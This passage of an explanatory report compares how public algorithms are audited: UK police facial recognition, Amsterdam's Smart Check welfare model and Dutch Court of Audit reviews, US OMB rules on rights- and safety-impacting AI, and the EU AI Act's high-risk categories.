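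In Mökander's terms, the laboratory carried out a technology-oriented audit and the ICO a mainly process-oriented one. The laboratory measured error rates but did not assess whether anyone belonged on a watchlist. The ICO checked that South Wales Police had obtained its watchlist pictures lawfully, but watching a demonstration can't reveal an error that occurs once in 6,000 faces.

The ICO also depended on what others told it. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), it complained that it had only just learned of the bias in the national database search, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. This doesn't make its rating of the Welsh forces wrong, because South Wales Police had its own software from another supplier.

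Later audits went less well. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the ICO's August 2026 report on five forces, which found inconsistent compliance and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Among other things, the ICO wanted forces to check their systems for accuracy and bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* adds that forces complied better when using the technology live than retrospectively, though live use attracts more public criticism.

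Essex Police was one of the forces audited, and it had already stopped using live facial recognition because of a test. It had commissioned two tests, one from the University of Cambridge and one from the NPL. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that in both tests the software was best at recognising Black men who were on the watchlist. Cambridge found the difference statistically significant, but the NPL did not. Neither found that the software wrongly flagged any group disproportionately. The force decided that a threshold of 55, on that software's own scale, was fair.

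### The exemption at New York's motor vehicles department

None of these checks can help if an organisation decides that its facial recognition doesn't count as AI. In April 2025, Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, published an audit of how four state agencies governed AI. The agencies were responsible for older people, prisons, transport and motor vehicles. He did not examine how accurate their systems were.

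The Department of Motor Vehicles was the only one of the four with a policy requiring review of AI systems, according to *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025). But GovTech reported that the department had exempted its facial recognition software from that oversight, even though the state's technology office had determined otherwise. The department disputed some of the findings.

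The agency with the best written rules had thus excluded one of the systems that most needed them. An auditor who read only the policy, or who tested every system on the department's list of AI, would have missed this. The state's technology office couldn't easily have caught it either, because it kept no inventory of the AI agencies used. Auditors therefore need to look for systems independently, for instance in purchasing records.

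### Can an accurate system fail a rights audit?

The police argue that live facial recognition is accurate, useful and often less intrusive than other ways of finding someone. Essex Police credit it with more than 120 arrests, including some for robbery and serious sexual offences, and with finding missing people. The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests from 2,077 alerts. Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* includes the police's reply that there had been no wrongful arrests.

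Civil liberties groups object to the scanning itself. Big Brother Watch says that live recognition as a tool of mass surveillance "has no place in a democracy like Britain", and that Essex Police scanned 2.5 million faces with a system they hadn't tested. Better software would address the complaint about testing but not the objection to surveillance. The Metropolitan Police's figures imply roughly 3,500 faces scanned for every arrest, and nearly all of the people scanned were not wanted for anything. The EU's AI Act largely prohibits police from using live recognition in this way.

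Under British law, police use of facial recognition must be lawful, fair and proportionate, and accuracy is only part of that. Suppose a court cancels a woman's arrest warrant but the police forget to take her off the watchlist. The software recognises her, and officers stop her in the street. A rights auditor would count this as a wrongful stop, even though laboratory testers would count the identification as correct.

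Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition, on privacy, data protection and discrimination grounds. He won on appeal in 2020, as Biometric Update reported in *Live biometric facial recognition use by South Wales Police ruled unlawful*. The court objected that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also objected that the force hadn't done enough to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that the software was inaccurate.

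The court also did not accept that scanning a crowd is always disproportionate, so the civil liberties groups' broadest claim remains more a political argument than a legal one. To judge a particular deployment, an auditor would need to know how serious the alleged offences were and how many of the suspects officers could have found by ordinary means. The number of arrests doesn't show either. The auditor would also need to know who is on the watchlist, because even with perfect software, officers will stop more people from a group that the list over-represents. Essex Police don't routinely record the demographic make-up of their watchlists.

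## Audits of Dutch welfare algorithms

People who need welfare can't use another provider if they distrust the government's software. The government can also demand their bank statements or visit their homes to check what they have told it. Public auditors in the Netherlands therefore have to examine whether a system is lawful, whether it is worth the money and whether people can challenge its results, as well as its error rates.

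These audits followed a scandal over childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles and, over six years, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefits fraud. Most were migrants or migrants' children. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

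### Nine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer) is the national audit office, not a law court, and is independent of the ministries it audits. The government had no common set of requirements for its algorithms, so the Court drew up a framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), based on existing laws, guidelines and standards. It has five parts:

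- Governance: whether the organisation has set a goal for the algorithm, made someone responsible for it and regularly reassessed the risks.
- Data and model: whether the data are representative, and whether anyone checks for bias and monitors the results.
- Privacy: whether the organisation collects only the data it needs and tells people how it uses them.
- IT controls: who can open or change the algorithm, and whether a log records what they do.
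- Ethics: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and transparency. The Court links these principles to questions in the other four parts.

In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Court applied the framework to nine algorithms, each at a different organisation. It chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought were most likely to be used improperly. It left out pilots and discontinued systems, so the audit did not cover the risk model that the benefits agency had stopped using in 2020.

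Seven of the nine algorithms were simple, such as decision trees and programs that match records. New York's hiring law and the US bank regulators' guidance leave out many such systems, but the Court included them because simple algorithms can affect people as much as complex ones.

The organisations explained how they limited each risk and supplied documents to prove it. The auditors also interviewed staff and inspected the models. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the remaining risk. An algorithm failed if the risk was still high on any important point.

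| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing office | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Passed |
| Fines collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Passed |
| Benefits agency | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
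| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Enterprise Agency | Assesses businesses' applications for COVID-19 support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreigner is already registered | Failed on several counts |
| Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts |

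The six organisations that failed did not know whether only authorised employees could open or change the algorithm and its data. The police predicted crime from past records but did not check for bias, although those records may partly reflect where officers used to patrol most. The Office for Identity Data had outsourced its algorithm without clear agreements with the supplier. It could not tell whether the algorithm still worked properly, or whether it rejected photographs of people of some nationalities more often.

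The auditors checked whether organisations had tested for bias but did not themselves measure error rates, so the results don't show which algorithms discriminated. In Mökander's terms, this was a process-oriented audit, although it covered the algorithm as well as the organisation.

The minister responsible for digital affairs asked the ministries' own experts whether it was safe to keep using the six algorithms while the organisations fixed them, and the experts said it was. Some of the organisations disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying".

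### From nine algorithms to 433 AI systems

Two years later the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems. They reported 433 that they were using or had used, according to the Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) adds that 120 were in regular use and 167 were experiments.

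The organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35% of those in use, they did not know whether the system met expectations, sometimes because nobody had set a goal. Only 5% were in the public Algorithm Register. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. This incentive is the weakness of the Ladder approach to coverage. The study covered far more systems than the 2022 audit, but it relied mostly on what the organisations said about themselves.

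In August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025). On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported that the benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm that the Court had criticised in May 2025.

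That algorithm finds parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that the agency can offer them a personal adviser before they get into debt. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of whom the agency had found with the algorithm. But colleagues who look for benefit abuse could also read the advisers' notes. An auditor who tested only how well the algorithm identified these parents would have missed this access.

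The Court has also returned to the data behind public services, warning in *Rijksoverheid beschermt persoonlijke data Nederlandse burgers en bedrijven onvoldoende* (2 December 2026) that government registers were not resilient enough against disruption and misuse.

### The design of Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows how much an audit's result can depend on the stage at which it is done. When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or make a home visit. By the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model intended to eventually take over the caseworker's decision. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations, and avoid bias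 against vulnerable groups.

*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical part of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the design of Smart Check. The system was an explainable boosting machine, a type of machine learning model whose scores people can trace back to the inputs. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postcodes. The model gave each application a score and flagged those above 0.56 as worth investigating.

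The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

### Bias tests before use

The city had to decide what it meant by a fair model. These are the results for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
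|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants are at a disadvantage on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants on the last. Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but the choice made the gap look smaller. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off by that measure, while their false positive rate was 70% higher than that of Dutch applicants. An honest applicant would care more about the false positive rate.

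The city then ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

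To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found problems with 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones. If each Western problem case counts as 1.25 cases and each non-Western one as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 problem cases. For applicants without problems, the weights are swapped, with each Western case counting as 0.83 and each non-Western one as 1.25. The model is then less likely to associate inputs that are common among non-Western applicants with problems.

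Reweighting nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap between men and women remained. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, as did the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. An imperfect model usually can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once, but a more accurate one may narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse's claim that such trade-offs are mathematically inevitable when problems are more common in one group is therefore a little too strong.

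The city was satisfied with the reweighted model, which was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project, and the city had carried out several impact assessments, including one on human rights. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the project's risk management also relied on the Court of Audit's framework.

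### What changed in the live pilot

In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a wrong flag could lead to a real investigation.

| Who or what made the first selection | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before use | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
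| Reweighted model, before use | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also failed at its main task. It increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because the model was trained on data in which most cases were worth investigating. The city could have solved that by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

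Some of the difference may have been due to chance. In an invented example where the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the women's rate would be about 22% higher, but a gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. A pilot of this size therefore can't establish whether the difference was due to chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. He and others wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project.

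An auditor who examined Smart Check in the spring of 2023 would have had good reason to pass it, because the city had chosen a definition of fairness, found a bias, corrected it and checked the result. But the same model would have failed an audit that autumn under the same definition. The earlier tests kept a model with a strong bias against non-Western applicants from being used on real cases, but they could not show how the corrected model would perform on new applicants.

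In September 2025 the Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check still reflected the earlier stage. It listed the system as out of use, but also described it as treating groups more equally than staff did and as better at choosing whom to investigate. The entry did not include the pilot's results.

Lighthouse's own check was a third-party audit with unusually good access. The city provided the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse designed tests, and the city ran them and returned only totals for each group. This protected applicants, but Lighthouse had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Lighthouse found no sign of manipulation and judged that the discrepancies did not change the conclusions. It also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often,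 which the city had not looked for.

### What a public audit office adds

A technical auditor could have produced every figure in these tables. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) says it usually checks the government's annual reports and assesses whether policies have the intended effects and whether the government works efficiently. An office with that role can ask broader questions about an algorithm.

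One question for an audit is whether the algorithm is legal. Using nationality in the benefits agency's old risk model was discriminatory, but the agency may use it to assess housing benefit because applicants must be Dutch or have a residence permit. A bias test alone can't distinguish these cases. The law can also rule out a system that works. In 2019 the Social Insurance Bank tested a program that looked for misuse of personal care budgets. The results were promising, but the health minister stopped it because using it nationally would have required a change in the law.

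An audit can also examine value for money. Amsterdam expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year, and estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The project looked like good value until the pilot showed that the model was no better than caseworkers. A performance auditor would also compare the project with other uses of the money. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled discussing whether the city could have hired more people to contact residents personally.

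Four of the nine algorithms in the 2022 audit could approve applications automatically, but only a person could reject one. The Court found that applicants received an explanation of the decision and could object to it. The right to object wouldn't have helped an applicant whom Smart Check wrongly flagged but who then received the full benefit. She might have had to let an investigator into her home and wait longer for her money, but she would have had no rejection to appeal.

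The Court's reports also note that the benefits agency needed more staff to check applications after it stopped using its risk model. When Amsterdam stopped using Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by the city's own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on human bias but repeatedly postponed it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. A fair audit would therefore test the caseworkers by the same standard as the model.

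In *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025) propose a framework for national audit offices generally. They find the Dutch framework very detailed but criticise it for not covering the effects of AI on human rights in general. They would also examine bias and fairness separately from robustness and safety, whereas the Dutch framework groups such matters under data and model.

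The new framework is broader in some ways, since it covers the whole life of a system and gives special attention to generative AI. But it leaves the underlying IT systems to other audits. Three of the six Dutch failures were mainly about IT controls, so an office that used only the new framework could have missed them. The Dutch approach seems better here, because a fair model is of little use if an unauthorized employee can change it.

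### Who decides whether the system should exist

The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients in Amsterdam, persuaded the city to drop age and some other inputs from Smart Check, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate. At that rate, about 48 of the 1,600 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent. The model was also meant to find serious mistakes, which are more common than fraud, and this weakens the council's argument. Still, no bias test could settle whether it was proportionate to run the algorithm on every application.

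Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected to judging people by data about past behaviour. He suggested looking instead for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. A system for finding them would also need an audit, as the benefits agency's algorithm for offering help shows.

One objection to auditors taking up this question is that politicians should decide it. How many honest people a city may investigate to catch one fraudster is a matter of values, and voters can't remove an auditor who gets it wrong. A public audit office also depends on its reputation for neutrality, which it could lose by declaring that a lawful policy should not exist.

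Auditors can check whether politicians made the decision to use an algorithm, and whether they knew enough to make it. In Amsterdam, officials had worked on Smart Check for years before the city council learned of it in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (2023), a study of a national system for detecting welfare fraud, found that political accountability before a system is in use is vital but precarious. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, a court ruled in February 2020 that the law behind that system violated citizens' privacy.

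In a 2023 report on the city's algorithms, Amsterdam's local audit office urged the city's executive to make decisions about fairness itself, and to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm isn't biased. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the executive agreed and promised that officials would submit high-risk algorithms to it for approval. In Rotterdam, the council asked the local audit office to take a second look at the city's algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI (deel 2)*.

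This division of labour seems right. An auditor can establish whether a system is legal, how many people it would wrongly flag, what it costs and whether a less intrusive method would work as well, and elected politicians can then decide whether to use it. But the audit has to come early enough to inform that decision. The Court of Audit's 2022 selection excluded pilots, so it would not have included a system like Smart Check until the city was using it routinely. Brand and colleagues place the question of whether AI suits the problem at the start of the design stage, when politicians can still reject the system before the city has spent much money or investigated anyone.

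## How US federal agencies separated and then merged rights and safety checks

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, told them to check some of their AI systems for dangers to safety and others for dangers to people's rights. In April 2025, under a new president, OMB put both kinds of system into a single category and dropped several of the rights checks, although the agencies and most of their systems had stayed the same.

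OMB calls for checks by the agencies themselves, not third-party audits. The reviewer works for the agency and only has to come from outside the project. In the 2024 version, the reviewer could be the agency's chief AI officer, whose job also includes promoting AI. Outside audits are occasional and come mainly from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

### Safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI

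Young (2024), in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the first approach. Shalanda Young was OMB's director at the time, and her memorandum is usually called M-24-10. It defined two categories:

- Safety-impacting AI produces an action, or serves as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.
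- Rights-impacting AI serves as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation, with a legal or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services.

M-24-10 also listed uses that agencies had to presume affected safety or rights. The safety list included controlling dams and power grids, moving vehicles and choosing whether to summon first responders. The rights list included identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants, scoring credit and deciding who gets government benefits. Medical diagnosis was on both lists.

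The rules did not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems. They also excluded software that only follows human-written rules, which the Dutch auditors would have included.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to complete the checks or stop using the AI, unless they got an extension or a waiver. OMB set no maximum error rate. Each agency had to decide whether a system's benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. If a vendor kept its model secret, the agency could send test inputs to the model and study the outputs.

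### What survived in 2025

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, replaced M-24-10. AI is now "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition no longer includes the environment.

| Check | Safety-impacting (2024) | Rights-impacting (2024) | High-impact (2025) |
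|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review by someone outside the project | Yes | Yes | Yes, as part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring in use | Yes, with new tests at least yearly | Yes, with new tests at least yearly | Yes, but with no fixed interval |
| Training for operators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human oversight or a fail-safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
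| Plain-language public notice | Yes | Yes | No, but most agencies still publish an inventory |
| Comparing performance between demographic groups | No | Yes | No |
| Consulting affected people | No | Yes | Only a way to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Telling people about an adverse decision that used AI | No | Yes | No |
| Human review or appeal | No | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
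| Choosing a human instead | No | Yes, with exceptions | No, except in some pilots |

The new rules still mention discrimination. The impact assessment must describe any data about legally protected groups, possible effects on civil rights, and how the agency plans to deal with harms it anticipates, such as unlawful discrimination. But the agency no longer has to measure whether the system works worse for some groups.

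The internal review is also weaker. Under M-24-10 the reviewer had to make sure that the system worked and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Now the reviewer notes any concerns, and another official signs a form accepting the risk.

### A dam and a benefits screen

If an agency used a model to open a dam's gates before a flood, M-24-10 required it to test the model in conditions as close as possible to real storms, have someone outside the project review the results, and test the model again at least once a year. The agency also needed a fail-safe for times when no operator could step in. M-25-21 requires almost the same things, except for the yearly test. The right to appeal adds little in this case because an appeal cannot undo flood damage.

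Suppose another agency uses a model to screen disability claims and refuses any claim the model flags unless the claimant sends more evidence. Of 10,000 valid claims, 8,000 come from a majority group and 2,000 from a minority group. The model wrongly flags 160 of the majority group's claims (2%) and 120 of the minority group's (6%).

Under M-24-10 the agency had to compare the two groups, so it would have found that the minority's error rate was three times as high. If the disparity led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, the agency had to reduce it. If it couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions. It also had to consult people who represent claimants, tell refused claimants that it had used AI, and offer an appeal where practicable. Claimants could usually ask for a person to handle the claim instead, but not if the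 model's only purpose was to detect fraud.

Under M-25-21, the agency could meet the testing requirement by reporting only the overall error rate of 2.8%. It has to plan for discrimination it anticipates, but it may not anticipate a gap it has never measured. A refused claimant can still appeal, but may not know that a model flagged the claim.

### Waivers and easier ways out

Both memoranda allow an agency to waive a check for a system if the check would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The chief AI officer must make this decision personally, based on a written risk assessment of the system, and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must renew its waivers every year and publish a summary of each, as far as the law allows. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also requires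 agencies to provide information about waivers when they report their AI use.

M-25-21 makes it easier for an agency to decide that a system isn't high-impact, which exempts the system from every check. Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer made this decision and needed a documented risk assessment to overturn a presumption that a system required the checks. Now another official can make the decision and only has to notify the chief AI officer in writing.

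The usual reason is that the AI isn't a "principal basis" for the decision. The agency screening disability claims could say that its caseworkers make the decisions and use the model's output only as advice. M-24-10 had the same phrase in its definitions, but its lists of presumed uses also covered AI that significantly influenced a decision, while the newer list covers only AI that is a principal basis for one. Employers can avoid New York's bias audit in much the same way.

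FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies. She said it can be hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process. Her test of whether AI is part of the process would be clearer, but it would cover many more systems, including some with very little influence on the decision.

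M-25-21 also exempts small, short pilots that the chief AI officer approves. The people affected should be able to opt out when possible. M-24-10 had no such exemption for AI in real use. Amsterdam discovered only in a live pilot that Smart Check's bias had reversed direction. A US agency could now run a similar pilot without completing all the checks, although it should still apply them where practicable.

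### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the checks for their high-impact systems or stop using those systems. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for its 90 high-impact systems in use, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact systems.

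Other agencies decided that systems they had labelled high-impact no longer belonged in that category. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system, and the Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory. An office assistant may well not be high-impact, but an outsider can't easily tell whether an agency is correcting a mistake or avoiding the required checks.

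The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation had posted no update and did not reply. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their faces. The department's latest public inventory dated from January, so it didn't cover any work on the app's checks in the last months before the deadline.

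FedScoop found very few waivers. In the example it gives, the Department of Energy excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. But the department also listed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver.

Inventories for the whole government show that agencies much more often took the other route, deciding that a use presumed to be high-impact was not. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists 445 of them as high-impact and another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then ruled out.

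The number of systems subject to the checks grew from roughly 340 in 2024, judging by FedScoop's percentages, to 445 in 2025. Their share of the inventory fell from about 16%, when the category was rights-impacting and safety-impacting systems, to 12%, when it was high-impact systems. Much of the drop is due to NASA, which listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Most of the 425 are research, and only one is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

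The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense, which doesn't have to list its systems individually. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* puts the department's total at 378 uses as of February 2026.

### What auditors found, and what agencies changed next

GAO's findings mostly concern records and guidance. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* reports that the Small Business Administration had not consistently disclosed its uses of AI. The agency had also identified no high-impact systems, though it may have missed some if its list was incomplete.

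GAO found that Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the entries include little about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. An agency can therefore fill in every field without giving the public a way to judge the system.

GAO also reviewed OMB's guidance against ten privacy challenges that experts had identified. HSToday's *GAO* reports that the guidance gave direction on two and did not fully address the other eight. In September, Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) described a report that found the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

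Since the deadline, some agencies have made the checks easier to avoid. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the stricter checks (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*), although M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in its AI directive, even for prohibited uses.

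The 2025 rules kept human oversight, but oversight requires staff. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

### One category or two?

The Trump administration justifies the change by arguing that the old rules slowed agencies down. In the White House (2025) announcement, the federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, blamed slow AI adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has also found that layers of AI guidance on top of purchasing rules can be hard for agencies and vendors to follow. However, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists low public trust among the causes of slow adoption, and weaker checks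 are unlikely to increase that trust.

A better argument for one category is that many systems threaten both safety and rights. For example, an AI system might listen to emergency calls and decide whether to send an ambulance. M-24-10 listed this use only under safety, so an agency could have tested the system thoroughly without finding out whether it missed more emergencies when callers had a strong accent. A single category with all the checks would have required the agency to test for this.

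OMB instead kept most of the checks that the two categories shared, extended appeals to safety systems, and removed the comparison between demographic groups for both categories. This supports the main objection to merging, that it makes discrimination checks easier to drop. If one list covers both dams and disability claims, comparing demographic groups can look like pointless paperwork for the dams. When rights-impacting AI had its own list, OMB couldn't have removed the comparison without openly deciding that people affected by benefit decisions didn't need it.

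But OMB could have merged the rights and safety checks without dropping anything, and the administration's wider campaign against diversity and equity programmes may explain the cuts better. Anti-discrimination law still applies to agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that M-25-21 kept a significant number of the earlier practices.

Even so, OMB should have kept the comparison between groups. GAO has pointed out that federal law requires OMB's guidance to identify best practices for addressing discriminatory impact. An agency has to look for such an impact before it can address it. OMB could keep its single category and require the comparison whenever a system's mistakes can affect identifiable groups of people. The agency with the dam would seldom have to do anything more, while the one screening disability claims would have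 to find out why its system wrongly flagged 6% of one group and 2% of the other.

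## Product safety and fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also has a single category, "high-risk", for AI that threatens safety or rights. A system can enter that category by two routes, and the route largely determines who checks it before it goes on sale. An outside body often reviews AI that is part of a dangerous product, while companies that develop AI for hiring, lending or welfare decisions mostly check their own systems.

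The Act's checks on high-risk systems are not yet compulsory. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The rules for uses such as hiring and lending now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

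This section follows two invented systems through each step. The first is an AI component in a surgical robot, which recognises arteries on camera and stops the robot's arm before it cuts one. The second is a model that a bank has built to score personal loan applicants. The robot's maker is the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", and the hospital is the deployer. The bank is both provider and deployer because it uses the model it built.

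### Regulated products and listed uses

The first route to high-risk status is through product law. Under *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself, as diagnostic software can be. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, lifts and toys.

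The artery detector meets the first condition because its purpose is to prevent injury. It meets the second because EU law requires an outside body to assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices.

A component can also be a safety component if nobody intended it to protect anyone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. This AI is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only learns when a household likes its heating on is not, because a mistake would just make the house cold or the bill higher. By the same test, software that steadies a surgeon's hand movements is a safety component, but software that picks video clips of the operation for teaching is not. The Omnibus has since added much of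 this distinction to the Act.

The second route is through a list of uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Scoring people's creditworthiness comes under essential services, so the bank's model is high-risk.

The bank's system would be high-risk whatever kind of AI did the job, even a language model, which the US bank regulators' guidance excludes. But the list covers only the scoring of people, not companies, and makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so the warehouse company's career-gap filter would again be out of scope if the auditor treated it as a separate system.

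### The exemption for minor tasks

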